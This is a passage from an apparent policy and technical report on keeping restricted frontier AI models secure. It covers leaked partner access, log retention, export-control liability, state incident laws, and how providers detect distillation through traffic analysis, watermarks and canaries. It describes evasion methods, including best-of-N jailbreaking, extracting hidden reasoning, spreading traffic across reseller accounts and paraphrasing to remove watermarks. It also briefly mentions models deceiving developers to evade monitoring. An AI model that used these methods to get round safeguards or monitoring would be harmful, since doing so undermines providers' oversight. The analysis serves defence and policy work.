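A vetted partner's contractors may gain access to the model without anyone having vetted them. A bank in a preview may pay an outsourcing company to maintain its code, and that company's staff may work for several other clients. The provider could ban sub-contracting, but outside firms often make the repairs that a preview is meant to speed up. A less disruptive rule would require the partner to name each contractor, give its staff separate accounts and take responsibility for what they do. The provider would then have more companies to check, and some partners would have to wait for access.

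The provider's own suppliers need the same treatment. The Next Web describes the April incident as a failure of vendor security as much as of model governance. A contractor that tests or labels data for one model seldom needs access to another, unreleased model, so the server should check permission for each model separately. Keeping a model's address secret is weak protection, because outsiders can guess addresses from patterns and former employees remember them. Separate permissions slow down contractors who do need several models, and someone has to keep the permissions up to date.

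A partner may also resell access, either openly as part of a product or quietly to anyone who pays. Contracts usually forbid this, as OpenAI's terms do, but it can be hard to detect. A reseller and a security company that legitimately scans its clients' software both send requests about many unrelated programs from one account. The provider can ask the company to label each request with a client's name, and it can then check a sample of those names against signed contracts. But the labels would reveal the company's customer list, which it may not want to share with a provider that sells its own security tools. The provider can also buy access from suspected resellers to see which account it comes from.

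### Authorised staff who act for someone else

The hardest leak to detect is an approved user asking questions on someone else's behalf. An engineer with approved access takes questions from a friend, a second employer or a foreign intelligence service, and passes on the answers. Device checks and allow-lists don't stop this because she is using her own credentials on her own laptop.

The partner has to compare what an engineer asks the model with what her job requires. It can tie her account to a project, so that someone who maintains a payment system cannot submit code from a power station. It can require a colleague to approve requests for working exploits, and it can review a sample of her sessions afterwards. These measures slow down urgent work and put honest staff under surveillance. They also depend on the partner, because the provider usually does not know what each engineer is supposed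 to be doing.

### Monitoring and confidentiality

Most of these controls need logs, but partners have good reasons not to want the provider to keep any. Their prompts contain private code and descriptions of unfixed flaws. A provider that stored every partner's prompts would hold a record of weaknesses in much of the world's software, which attackers would very much want to steal.

Many business customers, especially in regulated industries, had therefore arranged for zero data retention, under which the provider discards prompts and answers after processing them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) changed this for Mythos-class models, including Fable 5. From 9 June, Anthropic required 30 days of retention on every platform, although it later let some customers use Fable without it. Its reason was that some misuse shows up only across many requests. In best-of-N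 jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt in the hope that one gets through. Shared logins can also be detected by comparing requests, such as when the same account sends requests from Lisbon and Lima within ten minutes.

By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in limited cases, such as when an automated system flags them, and a log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires otherwise. Thirty days of logs would have covered the whole known period of the April incident. But if a leak went unnoticed for six months, the first five months of evidence would be gone.

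OpenAI tried to avoid the conflict. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on 19 August, says that OpenAI's existing safety systems for zero-retention customers check each exchange separately. The company was testing a new system, Private Safety Processing, that looks for patterns across related exchanges. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the system would send OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal while keeping the promise of zero retention.

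Anthropic then worked with more than 100 customers to design a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The logs stay in the customer's own cloud storage, under the customer's encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems search recent traffic for serious misuse, including signs of stolen or leaked credentials, and send any warning to the customer, without any Anthropic employee having to read the traffic. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases during autumn 2026 and let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention until it was ready, so for a time those customers had neither the old logs nor the new ones. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that customers must now also find staff to deal with the warnings.

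Sending warnings to the customer works well when the customer is the victim, since a bank that learns of strange activity on one of its keys has good reason to cancel it. It works badly if the partner is reselling access, or if the employee who reads the warnings is the one leaking. For a small vetted group, a provider could also keep its own record of the time, account, device, network address and size of each request, without the content. The provider could then detect most shared keys and some resale while keeping the partner's code private, but not an engineer who submits questions for someone else.

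### Why the size of the group matters

If each of the 150 or so partners that Anthropic added in June again has an invented 1 per cent chance of a leak in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78

The chance of a leak somewhere in the group is therefore about 78 per cent, even though a typical partner would go a century without leaking.

Partners share contractors, cloud companies and login software, so their risks of a leak are not independent, as the calculation assumed. In the extreme case, the only danger is one contractor that serves all 150 partners and has a 1 per cent chance a year of exposing all their accounts. Each partner's risk is still 1 per cent a year, but the chance of any leak in a year falls from 78 per cent under independence to 1 per cent. A leak would expose all 150 accounts at once, so the average number of leaked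 accounts stays at 1.5 a year.

Real groups are somewhere in between. If each partner has a 0.5 per cent risk of its own, and the shared contractor adds another 0.5 per cent, the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − 0.995 × 0.995¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.53

When partners depend on the same suppliers, the simple formula overstates how often leaks happen and understates how bad the worst year would be. A provider in this position should worry more about the suppliers its partners share than about how many partners it has.

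The formula also assumes that every partner has the same risk. If ten careless partners instead had a 10 per cent risk each and the other 140 had about 0.36 per cent, the average would still be 1 per cent and the chance of a leak would be almost unchanged, at 79 per cent. Removing the ten careless partners would cut that chance to 39 per cent, whereas removing ten partners from the original, equal-risk group would cut it only to about 76 per cent. A provider that can tell which applicants are careless would therefore reduce the risk far more by rejecting them than by accepting slightly fewer partners overall.

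Counting organisations is also a crude way to do this calculation, because individual people share passwords and sell access. Lindner estimated that thousands of people at the first 40 or so companies could probably use Mythos Preview. A partner that gives accounts to five engineers is a much smaller risk than one that gives them to 500, so the provider can reduce the risk by limiting the number of accounts, without excluding any partner. The count of 150 also leaves out the provider's own contractors, one of whom reportedly let the outsiders in.

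### Who would be liable under a licence

Suppose BIS again requires a licence for a hosted model, as it did in June, and grants one that lets a California developer serve a Finnish software company. An engineer at the Finnish company gives her login to a friend in Serbia, who uses the model for a month.

Under the ordinary definitions, the engineer has not reexported the model, because the weights have stayed in California. Sharing the login with a neighbour in Finland would not be an in-country transfer of the weights either, because they were never in Finland. But any controlled technology in the model's answers went from California to Serbia, and the licence covered only Finland.

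To treat the shared login itself as a violation, the government would again need to show that access to a model counts as a release. If a court agreed, both the engineer and her friend could be liable, because in section 734.15(b) of the EAR the Bureau of Industry and Security requires authorisation for any act that causes a release, whether "to yourself or another person". The engineer would have needed authorisation to let her friend in, and the friend would have needed it to log in. The same rule would apply to a foreigner who got into a restricted model by guesswork, without anyone's help.

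Under section 734.19(a), anyone who would need a licence to transfer technology or software also needs one to pass on "access information" if they know that this will lead to an unlicensed release. BIS's *Part 772* defines access information as information that gives access to encrypted technology or software in unencrypted form, such as a decryption key, network access code or password. A password for the storage system that holds the weights fits this definition. It would fit even if weights are legally more like object code than technology, because BIS counts object code for this purpose. The engineer's login is a poor fit because it never gives her friend the decrypted weights.

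Paragraph (b) covers software licence keys. BIS added it in December 2024, in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). A key that lets someone use software now has the same classification as the software and needs a licence whenever the software does. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *U.S. Export Controls on Software License Keys* explains that this includes keys that renew an existing licence to use the software. Unlike paragraph (a), paragraph (b) does not depend on what the sender knows. If the software becomes subject to a licence requirement after the first sale, every later key needs a licence.

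This gives the government a better argument than paragraph (a) does, because an API key does let its holder use software. A developer that e-mailed a new API key to Finland after receiving a letter like Lutnick's might have exported a controlled key, even if nothing else had crossed the border. The developer could reply that the paragraph covers only keys to software that customers receive, because it links each key to the export of the software it unlocks, and a hosted service involves no such export. That is the more natural reading, and it fits BIS's opinions on cloud services. Still, a cautious developer under a licence requirement would stop issuing keys abroad until BIS had confirmed that reading.

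### Knowledge and strict liability

Paragraph (a) of section 734.19 would protect an engineer whose login was stolen, because she did not knowingly pass it on, but not one who shared her login with a friend she knew had no licence.

Civil liability for an actual export is strict, so BIS could in principle pursue the California developer for sending controlled answers to Serbia, even though it honestly believed the user was in Finland. The developer's best defence is that section 734.15(b) concerns whoever causes the release, and the engineer and her friend caused this one. Its position would be worse if it had ignored a warning, because BIS can infer knowledge when someone consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them. A developer therefore gains little by refusing to monitor its accounts. If warnings go only to the partner, as in Anthropic's new system, the partner will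 often have the incriminating knowledge before the developer does.

The Finnish company would normally be liable if an engineer shared her login to get a job done faster. It would have a stronger defence if she had broken its rules by selling the login for her own profit. BIS can also attach licence conditions that bind the foreign recipient, such as a list of permitted users. BIS might struggle to collect a fine in Finland, but it could cut the company off from American exports, which could be worse for a software firm.

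The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who enter a computer without authorisation, which could include a thief with a stolen access key. But in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not break the Act merely by using access they are entitled to for an improper purpose. An approved engineer who put a friend's questions to the model herself would probably not break the Act, although she would break her contract and possibly the export rules.

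### Penalties and voluntary disclosure

BIS's *Part 764* defines violations and the sanctions for them. Under the Export Control Reform Act, a wilful violation is a crime that carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The maximum civil penalty for each violation is a fixed sum or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Congress set the fixed sum at $300,000 in 2018, and inflation adjustments had raised it to $374,474 by 2025. BIS can also revoke licences and bar a company from exporting.

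A model's answers cost very little, so the fixed sum would decide the maximum, and the total would depend on how BIS counted violations. If the friend in Serbia received 1,000 answers containing controlled technology and BIS treated each as a separate export, the maximum would be:

1,000 × $374,474 ≈ $374 million

If BIS treated the whole month as a single unlicensed grant of access, the maximum penalty would be $374,474. BIS would be unlikely to seek the larger amount from a company that had accidentally lost control of one account, but a developer negotiating a settlement would know that it could.

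The company can improve its position by reporting the leak to BIS's Office of Export Enforcement, because under BIS's *§ 764.5 Voluntary self-disclosure*, officials count disclosure in a company's favour when they decide on a penalty. Although disclosure is voluntary, deliberately not disclosing a significant apparent violation counts against the company, so one that finds a serious violation and does not report it takes a larger risk than one that never found it. The rule that revised BIS's procedures (Federal Register, 2024) lists the memoranda in which BIS had developed this policy since 2022.

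Deciding whether to report leaked access is awkward because the company may not believe that it exported anything. If it reports the leak as a violation, it would seem to accept the government's theory that giving access is an export. It could instead report the facts and say that it disputes the theory, which would make sense if the outsider was in China or Iran, or had asked for help with an attack. A login that a Finnish engineer lent to a colleague for an afternoon would be much easier to leave unreported. Anthropic has less choice than other developers because it promised in June to report malicious activity and significant patterns of misuse to the government.

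### Incident reports to the states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The statute covers unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft or alteration, if death or bodily injury results. It also covers loss of control over a model if this causes death or injury, harm from a "catastrophic risk", and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring.

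Leaked access to a hosted model is not on this list. California requires a report of stolen weights only after someone has been hurt. The April incident would not have qualified, because the outsiders are not known to have reached the weights and nobody was injured.

A leaked account could lead to a catastrophe reportable under SB 53, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. For cyberattacks, however, the definition covers only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal used a leaked account to direct an attack step by step and caused $2 billion of damage, the developer might have no duty under SB 53 to report it.

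New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 counted "unauthorized use of a frontier model" as a safety incident if the use gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under that wording, Anthropic might have had to report the Discord group, depending on what its members had done with Mythos Preview. Legislators later brought the act's definitions close to California's, so the final version does not require companies to report leaked access alone.

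Both state laws require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A developer could therefore be fined if its framework promised to restrict a dangerous model to vetted users and it then left the model open to a contractor's staff. It would still have no duty to tell the state that outsiders had used the model.

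## Detecting a model copied through its answers

After a provider closes a leaked account, the account's user can still distil the model if they have saved enough of its answers. A vetted partner could also distil the model, or sell its saved answers to a laboratory that would. Developers look for signs of distillation in traffic on their own servers and, later, in the models competitors launch.

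### How one model learns from another

A laboratory that wants a better programming model starts by collecting thousands of programming tasks. It sends them to a stronger model, the teacher, and saves each task with the teacher's answer and any reasoning the teacher shows. It then throws out the bad answers, which is easy with code because the laboratory can run each program and keep the ones that work.

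Next it fine-tunes its own model, the student, on what is left. The student predicts each of the teacher's answers one token at a time, and training adjusts its weights to make the teacher's actual tokens more probable. Training reduces this quantity:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | everything before it)

N is the number of tokens in the teacher's answers, and p is the probability the student gives each one. If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 0.1, that token adds about 2.3 to the sum. Once training has raised the probability to 0.5, the token adds about 0.7. After many of these adjustments, the student also tends to answer new questions as the teacher would.

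The teacher can also score the student's attempts at a task, and training then favours whatever earned a high score. This leaves less evidence of copying, because a score has no wording that could carry a watermark.

Distillation is an ordinary technique that AI companies use to make cheaper versions of their own models. The student can acquire abilities beyond the subjects in the saved answers. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) says the company's own research found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even if the answers contained little about either. The teacher's safeguards do not carry over, because some are separate classifiers on the provider's servers and the laboratory can leave the teacher's refusals out of the training data.

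The teacher's reasoning is especially valuable because it shows the student how to reach an answer. *Anthropic Reports Progress Against Distillation* (Xu Chao, 2026), an article for a Chinese financial news site, reports an Anthropic test on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. A student trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4 per cent, and one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8 per cent. The 8.6-point gap measures how much the full reasoning adds over summaries. Measuring the student's total gain from distillation would require its score beforehand.

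### What the developers have counted

OpenAI has complained publicly about distillation since early 2025. In February 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all accused Chinese companies of copying their models' abilities in coordinated campaigns (Uren, 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*).

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily send.

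Anthropic says it attributed each campaign with high confidence, using IP addresses, request metadata and the infrastructure behind the accounts. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in synchronised patterns, and Anthropic used the metadata to trace them to particular researchers. The metadata from Moonshot's campaign matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic launched a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

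Outsiders cannot check the request details. Details of this kind can identify who sent the prompts, but they are much weaker evidence of how much the prompts improved anyone's model.

By September, Anthropic had reported campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories, several of them far larger. The periods in the table differ, so the counts can't be used to rank the laboratories.

| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges Anthropic counted |
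|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |
| SenseTime | Not given | No count; bought saved conversations from data vendors |
| MiniMax | Not given | No count; ran its own reselling service through a shell company |

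The Alibaba figure replaced a much smaller one. In a June letter to American legislators, Anthropic had reported 28.8 million exchanges from 22 April to 5 June, or about 640,000 a day. The later total averages about 1.6 million a day. Either the traffic grew or Anthropic learned to recognise more of it. If Anthropic learned to recognise more, the other totals may also be too low.

All these campaigns used generally available models. Anthropic has seen no attempts to copy Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which only vetted users can access. This somewhat supports vetting, but Anthropic can count only the attempts it recognises, and it may not have noticed the Discord group in April until the press reported it.

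A partner could collect a useful number of answers through ordinary traffic. The hypothetical partner whose 50 engineers together send 8,000 requests a day would reach DeepSeek's February count in 19 days of normal work. Its prompts would be less varied than a distiller's, but an employee who sold the logs would still be selling many answers from a model that nobody else could query.

### Doubts about the size of the effect

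The American government has gone further than the developers. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory that names six companies and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measures how much Chinese AI as a whole depends on distillation.

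Two of the advisory's details also raise questions. The agencies include GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out, so its answers can only have gone into later versions. The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Kimi K3 was out by 3 August 2026, when *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) discussed the policy debate that Kimi K3 had set off. By then the public had had access to Fable 5 for a total of little more than five weeks. MiniMax's quick change of target suggests that this is long enough to collect answers for the last stage of training, but such a short period makes it unlikely that most of Kimi K3's ability came from Fable 5.

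Anthropic also has a stake in the argument. It supports export controls on chips and says people wrongly take the progress of Chinese laboratories as proof that those controls fail, when much of that progress comes from American models. Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that Anthropic used distillation in July to argue for tighter controls. Anthropic may be right, but settling the question would require training the same student model with and without the harvested answers, and only the laboratories could do that with their own models.

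### Signs in the provider's traffic

A single prompt almost never reveals that someone is distilling a model. Anthropic gives the example of a request for careful data analysis with complete reasoning, which any consultant might send. The request becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times. The NSA, CISA and the FBI advise developers to look for subscriptions with unusually heavy use for their price, new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and single accounts with as much traffic as a whole company.

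The provider therefore has to link accounts to each other. Two accounts might share a payment card, or stop sending requests in the same minute and resume together. Resellers make this harder by spreading requests over many accounts and platforms. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. If the provider bans one account, the reseller opens another, so Anthropic tries to trace the activity to an organisation and act against all of its accounts.

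Classifiers can also judge the requests themselves. Anthropic's two-stage classifier looks for attempts to extract Claude's hidden reasoning. Xu Chao puts its false-alarm rate below 0.1 per cent. If that rate applies to individual requests, a service with 50 million honest requests a day could wrongly block up to 50,000 of them. The partner with 8,000 requests a day would have at most eight false alarms, few enough for a person to review. The false-alarm rate does not show how many extraction attempts the classifier misses.

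Anthropic has also made Claude's reasoning harder to extract. Under a change it calls preserved thinking, new API accounts can no longer edit the conversation around that reasoning, a common extraction method. For Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the restriction covers every API account. Anthropic acknowledges that some developers had legitimate reasons for such edits. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack. Since 24 September, it has also charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block.

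Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that these measures cut the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99 per cent. *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle, quotes the figure as a fall in "reasoning tokens", so it doesn't mean that distillers collect 90 per cent fewer answers. Some distillers also switched to other models. Zhipu gave up on extracting cyber abilities from Fable and turned to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards.

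None of this stops a laboratory from buying other people's conversations with the model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this much harder to stop than direct attacks. If a partner's employee sells the logs, the partner's traffic looks legitimate because it came from real work, so the provider can only hope to recognise the answers afterwards.

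### A watermark in the text

In the best-known watermark for text, the provider chooses a secret key. Before the model writes each token, a formula combines the key with the last few tokens to produce a "green list" that contains a fixed share of the vocabulary. The provider then slightly raises the probability of every token on the list. A reader notices nothing, but anyone with the key can work out the lists again and count the green tokens in the text.

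Let γ be the share of the vocabulary on each list, T the number of tokens in the text and g the number that are green. Text without the watermark should contain about γT green tokens. The test measures how far the count exceeds this, in standard deviations:

z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

Suppose an investigator finds a 200-token answer on a reseller's website. With γ = 0.5, chance alone would make about 100 of its tokens green, but the investigator counts 130:

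z = (130 − 100) / √(0.5 × 0.5 × 200) = 30 / 7.07 ≈ 4.2

Unmarked text would score this high only about once in 90,000 tests.

A provider can give each partner its own key to find out which one leaked the answers. But with 150 partners it must run 150 tests, which raises the chance that at least one innocent partner's key scores this high to about 1 in 600. That may be enough to start an inquiry, but it is a poor basis for expelling a partner such as a hospital from the programme.

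More text solves the problem. If the investigator finds 400 tokens and 260 are green, the share is the same but z is 6, and the chance of a false alarm across all 150 keys falls to about 1 in 7 million. The watermark is weaker in text such as code and numerical answers, where often only one next token is correct and the provider cannot favour a green one without making a mistake. Unfortunately, code is among the things distillers most want.

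### What survives training

A student model trained on watermarked answers picks up a slight preference for the green tokens that the watermark favours. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on recognising copies of models that handle both images and text, describes this inherited preference as the usual basis for detecting distillation.

To test a student, the provider gives it many different openings and checks how often its next token is green. If the provider can download the student's weights, it can calculate the probability exactly. If the student is a hosted model, the provider has to sample one token for each opening and count. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, give a cautious upper limit on the chance of a false alarm, where n is the number of openings and s the average green share:

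p = exp(−2n(s − γ)²)

Suppose a student model picks green tokens 52 per cent of the time instead of the 50 per cent expected by chance. With 1,000 openings, the upper limit on the probability of a chance result this high is 0.45, which is no evidence of copying. With 10,000 openings, the limit falls to about 1 in 3,000.

The ordinary watermark is inefficient for this purpose. It raises every green token equally, including unlikely ones that a student will hardly learn to use. Xu and colleagues concentrate the mark on tokens that a student is likely to absorb. They don't know which student a distiller will train, so they use a stand-in model. If the stand-in gives a token the probability q, and gives all the green tokens together the probability L, the adjustment is:

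- q × (1 − L) for a green token;
- −q × L for any other token.

The provider multiplies these probabilities by L, which sets the strength of the mark. With L = 0.5, a green token with a probability of 0.4 gets 0.2, and one with a probability of 0.01 gets 0.005.

In tests by Xu and colleagues, their method did better than the ordinary watermark on school mathematics problems, general conversation and Python programming. On the mathematics problems, the p-value was 0.09 for the ordinary watermark and 0.01 for their method, with the teacher equally accurate under both. That is a clear improvement, but a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm would not justify accusing a company. Nor is it enough to identify one key among 150 partners' keys, because one or two keys unconnected to the copying could reach that level by luck. The provider could run more tests or strengthen the mark, although a stronger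 mark makes the answers worse.

In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) use a language model to rewrite the teacher's reasoning before the customer sees it, so that the answer stays correct but the reasoning is less useful for training. The same rewriting can plant a watermark, which they detected in student models with essentially no false alarms. In their experiments, a simple instruction to rewrite the reasoning maintained or improved the teacher's own performance.

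The agencies' advisory similarly recommends subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers. In a vetted group this could do real harm, because a wrongly suspected defender would get worse help with a serious flaw and not know it.

### Mixed data and paraphrase

Distillers rarely train on one teacher's answers alone. Suppose the green share would be 52 per cent if all the training data carried the mark, but only a tenth of it does. If the effect shrinks in proportion, the share falls to 50.2 per cent, and the test needs a million openings instead of 10,000 to reach the same 1 in 3,000. That is feasible if the provider can download the student's weights, but if the student is hosted, the provider would have to buy a million replies from the company it suspects.

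Real student models can keep more of the watermark than this suggests. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander and colleagues (2024), who had access to the student's weights, detected training on watermarked instructions with a p-value below 0.00001 when only 5 per cent of the training text was watermarked.

Paraphrasing is a greater threat because each green list depends on the tokens before it, so changing one word also changes the lists for the next few. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan et al., 2025) found that paraphrasing aimed at a particular watermark could remove the inherited signal completely. A distiller would have to run another model over everything it had collected, which for Alibaba would have meant 151 million exchanges, but this would cost much less than developing the abilities independently.

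A positive result shows that the student learned from marked text, but not how its developer got the text. People post chatbots' answers on public websites, and a laboratory that collects web pages may train on thousands of them without opening an account. A positive result for a key that belongs to one vetted partner is more informative, because that partner's answers should not be on the web.

### Canaries and similar behaviour

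A canary is an odd detail that a provider plants in its answers in the hope that it will turn up in any model trained on them. For example, the model might use the same random six-digit order number whenever one partner asks for sample code. If a competitor's model later writes that number in the same situation, coincidence is unlikely. The chance of a random match is about 1 in a million for one partner's number and 1 in 6,700 for any of 150 partners' numbers.

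The canary number must be harmless, since a planted error in security advice could compromise the partner's network. It must also appear often enough for the student model to learn it. Xu and colleagues note that models reproduce only a small part of their training data word for word, so a canary's absence proves very little, although its presence is strong evidence of copying. A distiller that notices the same strange number in thousands of answers can also delete it.

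Similarity tests work without a planted watermark. The provider asks the suspect model and several unrelated models the same questions, and checks whether the suspect's answers are unusually close to its own model's. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* recommends questions from the field that the distiller probably targeted, because the student will have picked up most of the teacher's habits there. Unlike with a watermark, the provider can't calculate the exact chance of a false alarm. The test's reliability depends on which unrelated models the provider chooses for comparison. Two developers who trained on the same public data may also end up with similar models without either copying the other.

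A company suspected of copying a model may be passing its customers' requests to the original. Anthropic found that Moonshot had secretly sent nearly 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and returned Claude's answers as if they came from its own Kimi model. An investigator who tested Kimi through its API during those days could have found a perfect match and wrongly concluded that Kimi was a copy, because the answers came from Claude. Testing downloaded weights avoids this mistake.

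### When partners pool their answers

Separate keys work best when only one partner leaks. Suppose two partners each sell half of a collection, and 65 per cent of the tokens in each one's answers are green under its own key. Under the other's key only half are green, as in unmarked text. In the combined collection, 57.5 per cent of tokens are green under each key, or 115 in a sample of 200, which gives a z of 2.1 compared with 4.2 for a sample of the same size from one partner. The key of a partner that leaked nothing would score that high about once in 60 tests, so with 150 keys the provider would expect two or three false matches.

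The provider can bring z back to 4.2 by testing more text, in this case 800 tokens. If *c* partners contribute equally, the provider needs *c*² times as much text, so ten partners would require a hundred times as much. Partners can also pool answers innocently, while repairing a program they all use.

Traceable codes deal with pooling by giving each partner a pattern of keys instead of a single key. Suppose the provider divides its answers into 80 blocks, perhaps by subject, and has two keys for each block. For each partner, it picks one of the two keys at random in every block. If two partners pool their answers, their patterns will agree in about 40 blocks, where the mark keeps its full strength. The chance that an innocent partner's pattern matches in all 40 is about one in a trillion.

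Larger groups are harder to trace. Five partners' patterns would all agree in only about five blocks. An innocent partner has a 1 in 32 chance of matching those, so four or five of the other 145 would fall under suspicion. The provider needs a longer pattern and a better way to score the matches. The mathematician Gábor Tardos designed such a code in 2003 for copies of digital works. Its length is:

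100 × *c*² × ln(1/ε)

Here *c* is the largest group the code must withstand, and ε is the chance of accusing a particular innocent partner. For five partners and a one-in-a-million chance, the logarithm is about 13.8, which the design rounds up to 14, so the pattern needs 35,000 positions. Later codes are shorter, but their length still grows with the square of *c*.

A provider could probably fit such a pattern into a large collection of leaked text. Doing so in a distilled model is much harder, because training blends all the subjects together and the student would have to preserve thousands of separate faint marks. Using one key per partner and testing a great deal of text is more practical for a provider worried about distillation. This can identify two or three partners who pool their answers, but probably not ten.

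### Whether a copied model is a controlled item

If a laboratory in Beijing distils an American hosted model, the EAR probably do not cover the resulting student model merely because its training data came from an American one. The laboratory made the student's weights in China, and they contain no file from the United States. The foreign direct product rules could cover the student only if BIS had named the American technology, software or equipment used to produce it, and no current entry names a general-purpose model. The only foreign direct product rule for foreign-made weights has covered nothing since November. If the laboratory publishes the weights, they are not subject to the EAR in any case.

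A saved answer that contains unpublished production technology for a five-axis milling machine stays subject to the EAR after it reaches Beijing. But obtaining some of the training data illegally would not make the finished model an American item.

China's rules would cover the student model more directly. The October draft would classify a closed model with more than 2 trillion parameters as restricted Chinese technology, even if much of the model's ability came from training on Claude's answers.

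American measures have so far targeted the companies rather than their models. In April 2026 the White House promised to share information, help develop best practices and explore ways to hold foreign distillers accountable, which Uren thought feeble. In mid-June Reuters reported that the Commerce Department planned to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on the Entity List. The administration held back to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that by mid-October the administration had not listed any company for distillation and had no comprehensive policy on it. The House bill on distillation, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283), had not passed by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to adopt it and the government to put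 the laboratories on the Entity List.

A listing would make it harder for a laboratory to buy American chips and software. It would do less to stop the laboratory from collecting a model's answers, because Anthropic already refuses customers in China and the laboratories get access under false names. If the listing covered everything subject to the EAR, a provider would also need a licence to send the laboratory any unpublished technology in an answer. Civil liability is strict, so a provider deceived by a reseller could in principle be liable for exports to a company it was trying to keep out.

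Martindale reports that China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese AI models. Uren doubts that enforcement would achieve much. Chinese students, programmers and hobbyists also buy access to American models through resellers, at 70 to 90 per cent below the official price. The resellers keep prices low partly by selling the logs to model developers. The resellers forge identity documents for their accounts, and when that fails they recruit people in poor countries to pass the checks in person.

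## Keeping weights on the servers and recognising a stolen copy

Someone who copies a model's weights gets the original model, not just the resemblance that distillation produces, and can run it without the provider's filters or logs. A leaked login exposes much less, because it gives access to the model but not to its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an Anthropic report on what appears to be the April leak of Mythos Preview. Contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, but nobody took any weights. Anthropic closed the route on the day it confirmed the problem.

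### Where the weights sit

*Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that researchers at AI companies still sometimes keep weights on their own laptops, though developers will probably confine the weights to data centres. When a cloud company hosts the model, the weights also pass through several places outside the developer's control.

The developer first sends the weights to the cloud company's storage as an encrypted file. The risk is greater when a server decrypts them to answer prompts and loads them into its own memory, then into the memory of its AI chips. At that point, an administrator who controls the server's operating system may be able to read them, and so may a technician who can open the machine. Backups and discarded drives are also a risk if anyone has saved the decrypted file.

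In a customer's private installation, like the one the bank in São Paulo wanted, the customer's staff control all these places. They also run the network, so the developer may not see how much data leaves the building.

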